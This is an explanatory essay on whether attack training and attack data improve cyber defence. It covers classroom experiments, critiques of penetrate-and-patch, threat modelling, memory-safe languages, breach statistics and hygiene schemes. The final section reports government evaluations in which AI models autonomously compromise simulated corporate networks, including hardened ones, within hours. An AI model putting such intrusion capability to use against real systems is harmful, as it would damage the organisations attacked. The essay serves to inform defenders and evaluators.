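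This also matters for training, because a student can become very good at attacks that nobody uses any more. Lindh wanted defenders to take attack classes but warned against outdated techniques that only penetration testers still use. Wright says he has rewritten the SANS course from the ground up since taking it over in 2019. Bejtlich's point also means that some of the most valuable attack knowledge comes from the defensive work of investigating what real intruders did, rather than from learning to break in.

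### Does attack training produce better defenders?

Very few people have tested this. The most careful attempt is Martin Mink's 2009 doctoral thesis, *Vergleich von Lehransätzen für die Ausbildung in IT-Sicherheit* ("Comparison of teaching approaches for IT security education"). In March 2007 Mink and his colleagues ran two three-day courses at RWTH Aachen University for about 40 students. They sorted the students by prior knowledge and assigned them at random to an attack course or a defense course. The lectures were the same, but many of the exercises differed. In one session the attack group learned to remove an intruder's traces while the defense group learned to search for them. In another, the attack group exploited a programming error while the defense group corrected errors in source code.

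At the end of the course, each student took over as administrator of a company computer on which Mink had planted twelve problems, including weak passwords, a rootkit, unneeded network services and a program that secretly recorded network traffic. Students could earn up to 15 points by finding and fixing these problems and completing three configuration tasks. They also took a knowledge quiz before and after the course and answered questions about their attitude to security. The gains in the table are calculated from Mink's group averages.

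| Measure | Attack course | Defense course |
|---|---|---|
| Practical test, all students (out of 15) | 6.11 | 5.70 |
| Practical test, students with little prior knowledge | 5.41 | 5.45 |
| Practical test, students with more prior knowledge | 6.82 | 5.96 |
| Gain on the knowledge quiz (out of 41) | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| Gain on the attitude questions (scale from -12 to 24) | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Students who considered their own computer insecure | 36% | 14% |

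The two groups differed by less than half a point on the practical test, which comes closest to measuring defense. Mink calculated a p-value of 0.529, so if the two courses were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. The apparent benefit for more knowledgeable students was not statistically significant either. With so few students, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The true difference could be anywhere from about 0.9 points in favor of the defense course to 1.7 points in favor of the attack course, based on a rough calculation from Mink's figures.

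The attack group gained more on the quiz, but Mink ran his significance test only on the practical results. The attitude scores are weaker evidence, because the second set of questions asked partly about good intentions, such as making more backups. The attack group gained more on that scale too, but it started lower and still finished lower.

The two groups also worked in a different order. Students from the defense course tended to check for weak passwords and open network ports earlier, while those from the attack course looked for rootkits sooner and more often found the program recording traffic. Mink suspected the attack group had a better sense of real threats. Joyce might have preferred the defense group's order, since weak passwords and unneeded services let intruders in.

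Several flaws in the experiment probably helped the attack course. The defense course ran first, and computer crashes cut its exercises short. By the following week, when the attack course ran, the teachers had solved the worst problems and knew their lectures better. They also knew what the experiment was about. Another flaw probably shrank any difference between the groups. Mink found it hard to separate attack from defense because administrators use many of the same tools as attackers, so both groups cracked passwords, scanned networks and installed a rootkit. He was therefore comparing a lot of attack practice with somewhat less. In 2008 he repeated the experiment with a sharper division but had not finished analyzing the results when he submitted the thesis.

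A later study, *Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?* by Hooshangi, Weiss and Cappos, points mildly the other way. The researchers analyzed a version of the guard exercise that 75 students at New York University completed in 2013, running 325 student attacks against 61 working guards in nearly 20,000 trials. Students who wrote good guards also tended to write good attacks, but the reverse did not reliably hold. That can happen if attacking well is the easier skill, which most good defenders and many poor ones have. The researchers concluded that teaching might do better to emphasize defense, but called for more work on cause and effect. Every student wrote the guard before attacking, so the data can't show whether practice in attacking would have improved the guards.

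Supporters of attack training sometimes argue from student interest instead. Kranch, who taught at the US Military Academy, checked attack and defense courses, including some from SANS, against a list of 116 core security concepts. He counted 103 in the attack courses and 110 in the defense courses, with 97 in both. He argued for attack courses on the grounds that they motivate students better, and that motivated students will keep learning in a field where tools soon go out of date. He calls attacking "more fun" in the blog version, *Why we should teach Offensive Cybersecurity (Hacking), First* (2019).

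Kranch may well be right that attacks motivate students. Mink had the same impression from years of teaching, and it is easier to show that a system is insecure, which takes one flaw, than that it is secure. But Kranch drew his conclusion from general research on games and motivation, and did not measure whether his own students became better defenders. He also found that defense courses cover some concepts in more depth than attack courses do, including monitoring and recovering from a breach, which make up much of a defender's job.

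So neither study gives good evidence that attack training improves defense, although Mink's quiz scores suggest that it may add to students' knowledge. Neither measured interest, so the claim that attacking motivates students better rests on teachers' impressions and general research about motivation. The studies also leave Lindh's claim largely untested, because neither group of students had to pick out a real intrusion from 12,000 alerts. Mink's students inspected a single computer that they knew to be faulty, and the New York students wrote short programs.

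## What do the critics say is wrong with the principle?

Marcus Ranum thinks security people spend so much time on attacks because they keep defending badly designed systems. Adam Shostack thinks most people can't think like attackers and would do better to start from the software they know. People who look for flaws professionally have replied to both criticisms.

### Ranum's case against lists of attacks

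*The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (Ranum, 2005) puts "default permit" first on its list. This is the practice of allowing everything except what someone has marked as dangerous. In the early days of firewalls, which control the traffic entering a network, managers would block three risky services and let everything else through. Whenever someone found a flaw in another service, the managers had to decide whether to block that too, preferably before an attacker used the flaw. Ranum recommends "default deny", or blocking everything except what the organization has decided it needs.

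Default permit requires a list of bad things, and Ranum calls keeping one "enumerating badness". A typical antivirus program in 2005 recognized more than 75,000 viruses, and by the industry estimates he cites, between 200 and 700 new pieces of hostile code appeared every month. Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his machine. If the machine ran only those, it would block all 75,000 viruses and any new ones.

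Ranum's argument for listing permitted actions instead of known attacks depends on who controls each list. Attackers keep adding to the list of attacks, so it never ends, and it doesn't help the first victims of a new attack. The defender writes the list of permitted actions, which is only as long as the organization's needs require and changes only when those needs do. Ranum once advised a client who wanted to divert any request to its online banking site that resembled a known attack. He persuaded the client to divert every request that did not match a complete list of the site's valid addresses instead. Writing that list required thorough knowledge of the website but no knowledge of attacks.

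He treats monitoring the same way. For his 1994 firewall he wrote a program that discarded every log entry he knew to be uninteresting and showed him the rest. It turned up conditions he would never have thought to look for. This partly answers Lindh, who wanted analysts to study attacks so that they could make sense of 12,000 security events. But the approach would work badly against password spraying, because each failed login looks like an ordinary typing mistake, and an analyst might well have set the program to discard those.

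Ranum would also change the ransomware example, in which CIS counts staff training as the defense against a malicious attachment. He thinks users would need fresh training every week and asks why they receive such attachments at all. He would have the company hold all attachments, delete any programs among them, and let staff fetch only approved file types.

Default deny keeps unapproved programs out, but it does much less against someone who misuses the approved ones. Any administrator who relied on Sendmail in 2000 would have approved it, and the exploit reached it as an email, which Sendmail was meant to receive. Ranum says his 30-program list would stop viruses, spyware, remote-control software and exploits that run installed programs the owner rarely uses, but he does not include attacks on programs in daily use. An intruder with a stolen password may also do nothing that the rules forbid.

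The list of permitted programs may also be long in a large company. A critic on a security mailing list imagined 1,000 users who needed 1,000 programs, which would mean managing a million separate permissions. Ranum answered that companies should give everyone the same standard set. That would cut the list to 1,000 entries, although he admitted that many users hate this arrangement. Joyce recommended the same measure, so at least one professional attacker agreed that it hinders attackers.

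### Penetrate and patch

Ranum uses "penetrate and patch" to mean attacking a finished system, fixing whatever flaw turns up and starting again. He wrote it as a seven-line computer program that loops until the testers find nothing, after which the owners congratulate themselves and eventually get hacked anyway. If the method worked, he argued, Microsoft's Internet Explorer would have run out of flaws by 2005, but people had been finding two or three a month for ten years.

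He contrasted it with Postfix and Qmail, two alternatives to Sendmail with very few known flaws. Their designers divided them into compartments with separate permissions. In such a design, the part that reads a stranger's email can be denied access to the password file, so an attacker who takes over that part gains much less.

Ranum dislikes hacking courses for the same reason. An exploit stops working once everyone has patched the flaw, so anyone who builds a career on exploits has to keep learning new ones. He thought the time would be better spent learning to design secure systems, and he predicted that the fashion for hacking would die out within ten years. It didn't, as the SANS course shows, but hacking's popularity doesn't prove he was wrong about its value. Still, he seems to underrate what students learn. Someone who studies how an exploit takes over a program also learns how the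 program arranges its memory, which is useful to know even after the flaw is patched.

### McGraw's version

Gary McGraw, then chief technology officer of the software-quality company Cigital, made a more moderate case for engineering. In *Software Security* (2004), he argued that the people who run networks invented firewalls and antivirus programs to protect faulty software they couldn't repair, and that only the people who write the software can remove its faults.

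McGraw adds that security is a property of the whole system and can't be added as a feature. A program may encrypt its messages perfectly and still have a flaw in the ordinary code that queries its database. He therefore wants security work at every stage of development. Designers write "abuse cases", which describe how the system should behave under attack, and rank the risks in their design. Programmers scan the code for common mistakes, and testers try to break the program.

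McGraw likes penetration tests more than Ranum does, but thinks people misread them. His *Beyond the Badness-ometer* (2006) compared automated security tests to a meter whose readings run from "Deep Trouble" to "Who Knows". He argued that failing an easy test proves the software is bad, but passing doesn't prove it is good. He wrote that such tests work better on networks, because everyone knows roughly how a firewall or mail server should be set up. In a mailing-list post, *ddj: beyond the badnessometer* (2006), he ranked penetration testing third among his recommended practices, but called it a bad way to start and warned against treating its results as a list of things to fix.

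McGraw told Waters (2004), in *Authors provide black-hat insights into security*, that anyone who wants to protect software must first understand how real attacks work. With Greg Hoglund, who had created the first documented rootkit for Windows NT, he published a book of 48 attack patterns with working code. But he complains that this knowledge goes to the wrong people, or attracts too much attention for its own sake. In an essay quoted in Schneier on Security's *Gary McGraw on National Cybersecurity* (2012), he wrote, "Exploits are sexy and engineering is, well, not so sexy".

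### The replies to Ranum

Errata Security, which carried out penetration tests, answered Ranum in *Why the "Pentrate and Patch" idea is not only great, but also essential* (2008). The firm had an obvious interest in the matter, but pointed out that Ranum did too, since he worked for Tenable, which sold tools for finding vulnerabilities.

The firm's main objection was that good testers do not work as Ranum describes. If they guess a user's password, they recommend a stricter password policy and regular checks, not just a new password for that user. If they exploit a buffer overflow, a common programming mistake, they recommend protections that make all such flaws harder to exploit. A test can therefore lead to a change in design. Testers may also notice problems that no single designer could. For example, separate teams may write an antivirus product's scanner, updates and user interface without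 realizing how a change in one part affects another.

Errata Security also answered the Internet Explorer argument. It said programmers kept adding code, and each addition brought more flaws. If they had spent ten years fixing Windows 98 and written nothing new, it argued, the flaws would have run out.

Its last point was that "do it right the first time" is useless to someone who doesn't know what right looks like. The firm still met programmers who didn't believe that anyone could exploit a buffer overflow, and the quickest way to convince them was to exploit one in front of them. McGraw similarly conceded that some executives needed a shock before they would act.

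Ranum's advice is also hard to follow in practice. Most administrators maintain systems that other people wrote, and many can barely get permission to install a patch, let alone demand a new design. They can use the advice when they next buy or build something, but until then their networks are full of flaws, and leaving those unpatched would make things worse.

Ranum moved some way toward his critics later in September 2005. In a mailing-list reply, *Re: Hacking's American as Apple Cider*, he wrote that a designer should prepare for the known kinds of attack, reasonable extensions of them, and some speculative new ones. The maker of a bank safe has to consider explosives, heat, cold and corrosive chemicals. Builders designed American forts of the Civil War era to withstand smoothbore cannon for months. Newer rifled cannon could destroy the forts in days, and would have needed only minutes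 if the builders hadn't made the walls thicker than necessary.

Ranum also accepted that engineers should test the parts of a system. The engineers of the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, couldn't test its main cables to destruction, so they tested samples of the strands. Ranum's position is therefore closer to McGraw's than his essay suggests. He wants designers to know how attacks work, which requires descriptions of the techniques, but someone who designs safes and knows that thieves use acid doesn't have to practice opening safes.

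### A test: memory-safe languages

Programming languages offer a fairly good test of whether design can achieve what patching could not. Suppose a program sets aside space for a 20-character name and a stranger sends 500 characters. In C and C++, the traditional languages for operating systems, nothing automatically prevents the extra characters from overwriting whatever comes next in memory. An attacker who chooses them carefully may get the program to run the attacker's own instructions. This is a buffer overflow, one of several mistakes called memory-safety vulnerabilities. Rust, a newer language, normally checks the length and stops the overflow, which protects programmers who don't know how the attack works.

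Google has been moving Android, its phone operating system, toward Rust for several years. It counted 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android in 2019 and 85 in 2022 (ThreatDown), and fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76 percent to 24 percent over six years. In 2025 it fell below 20 percent for the first time (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*).

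Vander Stoep, who works on Android at Google, also compared how often memory-safety vulnerabilities occurred in each language. Google had found one potential vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. One flaw is weak evidence for a rate, and people have had longer to search the older code. But even if Google had missed nine out of every ten flaws in its Rust, the rate would be 2 per million, still 500 times lower than in C and C++. The added security didn't slow the programmers down, either. Changes written in Rust spent about 25 percent less time in review, and Google had to undo medium and large changes about a quarter as often.

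These figures support Ranum's view that better design can prevent flaws that years of patching did not eliminate. They also weaken the objection that nobody can rebuild real systems, because Google achieved them without rebuilding Android. It concentrated on new code, and argued in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) that this quickly lowers the risk of the whole system. But new Rust code removes no flaws from the old C++, so somebody still has to find and fix those. Penetrate and patch probably contributed to the decline too. Errata Security had said that flaws never run out because new code brings more of them. Google prevented many of those new flaws, which gave patching a chance to catch up.

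Testing has also found flaws that the design didn't prevent. Android's one Rust flaw was a buffer overflow in code for reading images. It arose in "unsafe" Rust, the roughly 4 percent of Android's Rust code in which programmers may do things that the language can't check. Google fixed it before release, and a separate protection in Android's memory system would have made it impossible to exploit. In November 2026, Bae (2026) announced in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* that Microsoft researchers had used AI tools to find memory-safety bugs in Rust's standard libraries, on which other Rust programs depend. Some of the bugs could make even supposedly safe code misbehave.

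Memory safety also doesn't prevent other kinds of mistakes, such as failing to check whether a user is allowed to see a file. Android's November 2026 update fixed 216 vulnerabilities, including a critical one that let attackers run code on a phone without its owner tapping anything (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities*).

Data about flaws helped prompt the change, but they were not quite attack data. ThreatDown explains that Google counted the flaws in Android's security bulletins, which include ones that outside researchers reported for rewards and ones that Google found itself. These counts show where Android was weak, but not which flaws criminals were using. They were enough to show that one class of mistake accounted for three-quarters of the flaws, and later that the remedy was working.

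The remedy didn't depend on those counts. In *The Network Police Blotter*, Ranum (2000) criticized people who publish exploits and wrote that defenders already knew about buffer overflows and how to avoid writing them. Programmers were still writing them two decades later, so knowing about the attack evidently wasn't enough to prevent the mistake. A language that checks for overflows prevents most of them, whatever the programmer knows. In the Android case, statistics helped identify the problem and engineering solved a large part of it.

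### Shostack's objection

After Shostack joined Microsoft around 2006, he used to tell developers to think like an attacker. One developer took him aside after a meeting, called him an idiot and told him to give useful advice. The developer had no idea how attackers thought, and said that if Shostack wanted him to read a book about it, Shostack could write the product's features in the meantime.

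Shostack came to agree with him. In *Think Like An Attacker?*, a 2008 post on his blog, Shostack + Friends, he wrote that most people don't know what matters to attackers, how they approach a problem or even how they spend their day. He compared the advice to telling people to think like a professional chef. Most of us have eaten in restaurants, but we couldn't plan a menu or cook a hundred dinners in an hour. He wrote that learning to think like an attacker takes a university term or more, and that most people haven't done it.

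People who try to think like an attacker may also guess wrongly. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Shostack warns in his book on the subject that attacker thinking "may lead you to focus on the wrong threats". A developer who has read about government hackers might worry about zero-days and leave the factory password on the database. Shostack's *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake*, from 2016, cites President Obama's statement that Libya's tribal divisions were greater than his analysts expected. Shostack asks how well a programmer would judge a secretive group of hackers if intelligence agencies with billions of dollars could misjudge a society that was not trying to hide.

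The cryptographer John Kelsey answered in the comments on the 2008 post that designers usually like their own systems and spend their time thinking of reasons why an attack is impossible. He wrote that telling them to think like attackers gets them to look for reasons why it might work. As a consultant, he had often found serious flaws just by sitting with a designer and repeatedly asking why he couldn't do one thing or another. The designers already had the information they needed to find these flaws but hadn't looked for them.

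Kelsey's experience is good evidence that someone who asks hostile questions will find flaws, but weaker evidence that designers can ask those questions themselves, since Kelsey was the one asking. He suspected that the attacker's mindset was a talent that people could develop but probably not create. In *The Discipline of "think like an attacker"* (2008), Shostack called Kelsey's aim a great goal but asked how many people could step outside their own design. Another commenter, Ryan Russell, suggested that both might be right, because you can teach an individual programmer to think like an attacker but not programmers in general. Microsoft had to work with programmers in general, since it expected every product team to examine its own designs.

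### Finding threats without attack knowledge

Shostack's alternative is to begin with something developers already know, which is their own software, and give them a list of questions to ask about it. He and three Microsoft colleagues described the method in a magazine article, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues' *Threat Modeling*. Its checklist, STRIDE, takes its name from the initials of six threats:

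- spoofing, or pretending to be someone else
- tampering, or changing data without permission
- repudiation, or denying something one did
- information disclosure
- denial of service, or making a system unavailable
- elevation of privilege, or gaining powers one shouldn't have

Developers first diagram the people, programs, stored data and data flows in their system, and mark where data crosses from a part they trust to one they don't. Then they look up which threats apply to each element. Spoofing and repudiation apply to people. Tampering, disclosure and denial of service apply to data, whether stored or moving. All six kinds of threat apply to programs.

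For example, in a small login service for an online shop, a customer sends a name and password over the internet to a login program, which checks them against a database of accounts. The diagram has four elements if it leaves out the reply and the link to the database. The checklist gives two threats for the customer, three for the login request, six for the program and three for the database, so the developer has 14 questions to answer. The table shows three of them.

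| Element and threat | The developer's question | A likely answer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer: spoofing | How could someone log in as another customer? | By guessing a weak password | Lock an account after five wrong passwords |
| Login request: information disclosure | Who could read the password on its way here? | Whoever runs the café's wireless network | Encrypt the connection |
| Login program: denial of service | How could someone keep a customer out? | By typing five wrong passwords on purpose | Make the lock brief, or slow down repeated attempts |

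The developer needs no exploit detail for any of these threats. The denial-of-service threat comes from the lockout rule meant to stop password guessing, so whoever just wrote that rule is best placed to notice it.

The same example shows one of the checklist's limits, because a lockout rule does not stop password spraying. An inventive developer might think of that attack, but many who had never read about it would add the lockout rule and move on. Hernan and colleagues also tell designers that their software must withstand SQL injection and buffer overflows. They could do this only because someone had discovered those attacks.

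They also acknowledge that nobody has a well-established way to measure how good such an analysis is, and that parts which are safe separately may be unsafe when combined. In *Experimental Approaches*, Shostack (2014) suggests looking for unsafe combinations by having two teams discuss how their software fits together. Wherever the teams disagree, there may be a gap that an attacker could use. Errata Security wanted outside testers partly to catch such misunderstandings, but with this method the developers could find them themselves.

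Shostack bases his case on experience at Microsoft, and neither he nor Kelsey offers a trial comparing the two approaches. Some of that experience favors Kelsey. In a 2007 post for Microsoft, Shostack quoted his colleague Larry Osterman, who recalled early sessions in which a team sat in a room and asked what the bad guys might do. Osterman thought this was far better than doing nothing, although it was haphazard and not everyone could manage it. Non-experts also got stuck on the more formal methods that followed, which had as many as 11 steps and asked questions they couldn't always answer. A team working on Windows graphics software, for example, had to begin by listing its "assets", and only an expert could say what those were.

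In his 2016 post Shostack added that defenders still need to pay attention to what real attackers do, but don't have to put themselves in the attackers' place. On that view, specialists would follow new attacks and keep the developers' questions up to date.

### Which claims the criticisms damage

Shostack's argument and Ranum's point that exploits go stale both count against the claim that everyone who writes or runs software should learn to attack it. Neither shows that a team of specialists should avoid learning such skills, and the people who revise the checklists may well need them.

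Ranum's criticism of "penetrate and patch" is aimed at the claim that defenses should face test attacks. It undermines the practice of testing a system instead of designing it well, but not testing itself, since Ranum wants engineers to test components and McGraw wants them to test finished software too.

The argument about enumerating badness doesn't rule out using attack statistics to set priorities, even though CIS also works from a catalogue of known attacks. A virus scanner fails whenever its list lacks the virus, but a ranking of defenses can still be useful when many attacks are missing, as long as they wouldn't change the order much. Google, for example, didn't need to know every flaw in Android to see which kind was most common. Ranum's criticism does apply to the CIS coverage percentages, which leave out any technique that nobody has catalogued.

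Default deny also doesn't tell a company with a small budget whether to start by allowing only approved programs, filtering attachments or dividing up its network. Cost can settle part of that question, but neither Ranum nor Shostack offers a better guide to the rest than what attackers have been doing.

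## How much of the work does basic hygiene do?

Many security professionals say that attackers mostly use well-known weaknesses that routine maintenance would have fixed. If so, most defenders can protect themselves with very little knowledge of attacks, even if a few specialists need more.

The British company NCC Group, which breaks into clients' systems to test them, wrote in *Making defense as rewarding as offense* (2017) that attackers don't need even moderately sophisticated methods against most organizations, because a phishing email, a flaw in a website or an unpatched machine is often enough. It said the root cause in most cases was "basic IT estate hygiene issues". The essay gives no figures, and its main purpose was to make defensive work more attractive to people who would rather attack.

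The claim is partly that most successful intrusions used a known weakness with a routine remedy. It also implies that those intrusions would have failed if the victims had applied the remedy, which is harder to support. For example, if intruders logged in to a company with a stolen password, a second login step would have blocked that login. Criminals trying stolen passwords at thousands of companies would probably then have moved on to another company, but spies who wanted this company's designs would probably have tried another way in.

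### How intruders get in

Verizon's 2026 breach report covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Exploiting a vulnerability was the most common way attackers got in, ahead of stolen credentials, such as passwords, for the first time in the report's 19-year history (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). According to Security Point Break (2026), exploitation accounted for 31 percent of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, up from 20 percent a year earlier, and credential abuse accounted for 13 percent. The figure for credential abuse fell partly because Verizon now counts pretexting (tricking someone with an invented story) separately.

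The 13 percent also covers only the first recorded step of a breach. Passwork, which sells password software, points out that credential abuse occurs at some stage in 39 percent of the breaches. An intruder may exploit a flaw to get into one machine and then use passwords found there to reach other machines.

Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins for its clients, reports similar figures for 2025. Google's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) attributes 32 percent of first infections to exploits and 11 percent to voice phishing, in which the attacker calls an employee. Email phishing fell from 14 percent to 6 percent in a year. SecurityWeek adds that 10 percent began with an earlier compromise and 9 percent with stolen credentials.

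These numbers don't show that hygiene would have stopped most intrusions. Even if it could have blocked every exploit, stolen password and phishing email in Mandiant's cases, that would be only 47 percent. This assumption is generous, because some of the exploits used zero-days, for which no patch existed. Voice phishing is harder to prevent through hygiene, because a persuasive caller may also talk an employee into approving the second login step.

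The numbers don't disprove the claim, either. Hygiene also helps after the first step of an attack, since least privilege and offline backups limit the damage. Both reports also leave out attacks that hygiene stopped early, because those produce no breach for Verizon to count or Mandiant to investigate.

Mandiant's investigators write in Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) that the vast majority of successful intrusions "still stem from human and systemic failures". This resembles NCC Group's claim but is much broader, because it includes errors that patching could not have prevented, such as an employee believing a convincing caller.

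### Patching against the clock

Exploitation of a flaw supports the hygiene claim only if a patch was available and the victim had a reasonable chance to install it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the organizations Verizon examined had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on the list. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026) gives the previous year's median time to patch as 32 days. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that the median rose by almost two weeks, which makes the new figure roughly six weeks.

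Neglect is only part of the explanation. Security Point Break says organizations patched more in 2025 but still fell behind. Tenable, which supplied some of Verizon's data, says the number of flaws they urgently needed to patch rose significantly. Verizon's researchers thought this growing backlog did more than AI to push exploitation into first place, although they expected new AI models to make it worse.

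Attackers have meanwhile become faster. Mandiant estimates that the average time to exploit a flaw is now minus seven days, meaning that exploitation begins on average a week before the patch comes out, as Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026) notes. The average can be negative even if attackers exploit most flaws only after a patch exists. For example, if they began exploiting one flaw 40 days before its patch, another 5 days after and a third 14 days after, the average would be minus seven, but an administrator who patched within four days would have closed two of the three in time.

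The average also doesn't measure how many victims each flaw has. A spy agency may use a zero-day quietly against a few targets, and criminals may use the same flaw against thousands of companies once the patch has drawn attention to it. In that case, quick patching would protect nearly everyone except the first victims. The minus seven days and the six weeks measure different things, so subtracting one from the other would be a mistake. They do show that an organization patching at the typical speed gives attackers a long time to exploit even flaws that are publicly known to be under attack.

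Other kinds of hygiene can help when no patch exists. A company that has switched off a service it doesn't need is safe from a zero-day in that service. Administrators can also use the list of known exploited vulnerabilities to decide which patches to install first, much as they used SANS's list in 2000.

### Testing the controls on paper

Breach reports start from failures, but researchers can also start from a set of hygiene measures and ask what they would prevent. They have done this for Cyber Essentials, a British government certification scheme launched in 2014 that requires firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection, and patching.

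The scheme itself came from studying attacks. The NCSC, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recalls that its forerunner investigated attacks on several large organizations. The attackers were capable but did not use cutting-edge techniques, and the investigators judged that at least one of the five controls would have stopped each attack from progressing. The same reasoning produced the CIS Controls, and in both cases it led to a short list of routine measures.

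In *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, Such, Ciholas and colleagues randomly selected 200 of the 10,488 vulnerabilities published over two years. They reviewed the networks and settings of four small or medium-sized firms (a finance company, a scientific services group, a web developer and a hotel business) and interviewed staff to find out which of the 200 applied at each firm. Two researchers then independently judged whether the five controls would deal with each vulnerability.

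Of the flaws, 137 exposed at least one firm to attack. The researchers judged that the controls would fully mitigate 95 of these (69.3 percent) and partly mitigate 40 (29.2 percent). The remaining two were in products that had to be replaced because nobody could fix them. In 38 of the 40 partial cases, the firm would stay exposed until an outside supplier released a patch.

The researchers didn't run penetration tests on the firms, because small businesses usually have no spare system to test on and a test could have interrupted their work. They also assumed that each firm would apply the controls almost perfectly. Patching contributed more than any other control, but a flaw in a fully patched program is closed by definition, so this result shows only that suppliers eventually fix most published flaws and that a firm which installed every fix would be much safer. Verizon's 26 percent figure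 suggests that many real firms don't install every fix.

Each flaw in the sample also counted equally, whether or not criminals ever used it, much as each technique does in the CIS coverage figures. Such and colleagues considered only flaws that a stranger could exploit remotely with widely available tools. They left out phishing, dishonest employees and targeted attacks, which they described as growing concerns.

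### Where "99 percent" comes from

People who promote hygiene often quote very high percentages, such as the claim that Cyber Essentials mitigates 99 percent of vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit over the internet. That figure comes from the 2015 report on the same research, *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness*, and appears to include partial mitigation, since 69.3 percent fully mitigated and 29.2 percent partially mitigated add up to 98.5 percent. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) describes the 2015 results differently, as 131 of 200 flaws mitigated, or about 66 percent. None of these figures measures the share of attacks that the controls stop.

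Insurance data come closer to measuring real harm. Government Technology's *Ten years of Cyber Essentials* cites research by insurers that organizations with the controls are 92 percent less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. The article doesn't explain how the insurers chose the organizations or whether they compared similar ones. This matters because certified organizations differ from the rest in other ways. They may have more technical staff, newer equipment or managers who worry about risk.

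A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that firms with full-time technical staff have a 1 percent chance of making a claim each year and other firms have a 10 percent chance, whether or not they are certified. If 90 percent of certified firms have such staff but only 10 percent of uncertified firms do, then 1.9 percent of certified firms would make a claim each year, compared with 9.1 percent of uncertified firms. Certified firms would be 79 percent less likely to claim, even though the certificate had no effect.

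The real certificate surely does something, and the comparison can also understate its effect. A bank that expects attacks may work harder on its hygiene than a bakery does and still suffer more attacks, and a company with good monitoring will discover intrusions that a careless one misses. Without knowing how the insurers made their comparison, we can't tell how much of the 92 percent comes from hygiene.

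A case study from the NCSC partly avoids the problem. A large wealth-management company asked its network of over 2,800 independent businesses to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, a version of the certificate, and saw around 80 percent fewer security incidents. Because the request went to the whole network, the careful firms weren't the only ones to sign up. But the comparison is over time within one network, so incidents might have fallen for another reason, such as a change in what criminals were doing or in how the firms reported problems. The company could have learned more by choosing at random which businesses to certify first and comparing them with those still waiting.

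Of these figures, the 80 percent is probably the best evidence that hygiene prevents a lot of trouble for small firms. But it is one company's experience, and the agency that promotes the scheme chose to publicize it.

### Simulated networks and AI attackers

All of this evidence is about attackers who were mostly human and had limited time. An opportunist might give up on a company after an hour because easier targets were available. An AI model can keep trying for much longer at little cost.

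The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built simulated company networks for them to attack. One, "The Last Ones", is weakly defended, and an attack on it takes 32 steps from first exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version succeeded in 6 of 10.

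Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which the company had not specifically trained for cyber tasks, reprints AISI's results from that summer. An early version of Opus 5 completed The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts. AISI also tested it on "Doing Life", a similar network with some basic hardening. Every machine had antivirus software, the administrators had disabled outdated protocols, and traffic needed a cryptographic signature to prevent tampering. Opus 5 never finished, but its best attempt reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model.

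Hardening therefore made a difference, though perhaps not a large one. AISI treated the result as further evidence that models can work their way through a small network with baseline hardening when nobody responds to the attack. Both networks contained a planted attack route, and the model started inside the network.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, called Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The NCSC helped review the design. Zero Energy imitates a firm doing sensitive research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of its protections, including separate login systems for the corporate, management and research parts of the network, a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that blocks malicious programs. AISI did not deliberately build in a route through the network. The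 model had to obtain the scrambled password of the research network's main administrator account, the kind of secret Joyce warned about when he discussed "pass the hash".

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| Simulated network | Defenses | Planted route? | Results |
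|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak | Yes | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10, later 6 of 10. Claude Opus 5: 8 of 10 |
| Doing Life | Basic hardening | Yes | No model had finished by July 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | Stronger, with separated parts | No | GPT-5.6 Sol: none. GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs. GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Besides looking for known mistakes, the models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools.

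When Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in April, AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Less than eight months later, newer models had beaten a network that was much better protected than most small firms' networks but lacked some defenses that a well-run company would have.

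People who believe in hygiene can point to several failures of it in Zero Energy. The machines' patches dated from before September 2026. AISI had switched off some Windows protections, including one for stored login secrets, because they worked badly in the simulation. A router misconfiguration also let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first taking over a machine on the outer edge. A real company without these failures would have been harder to attack, though AISI's results can't show by how much.

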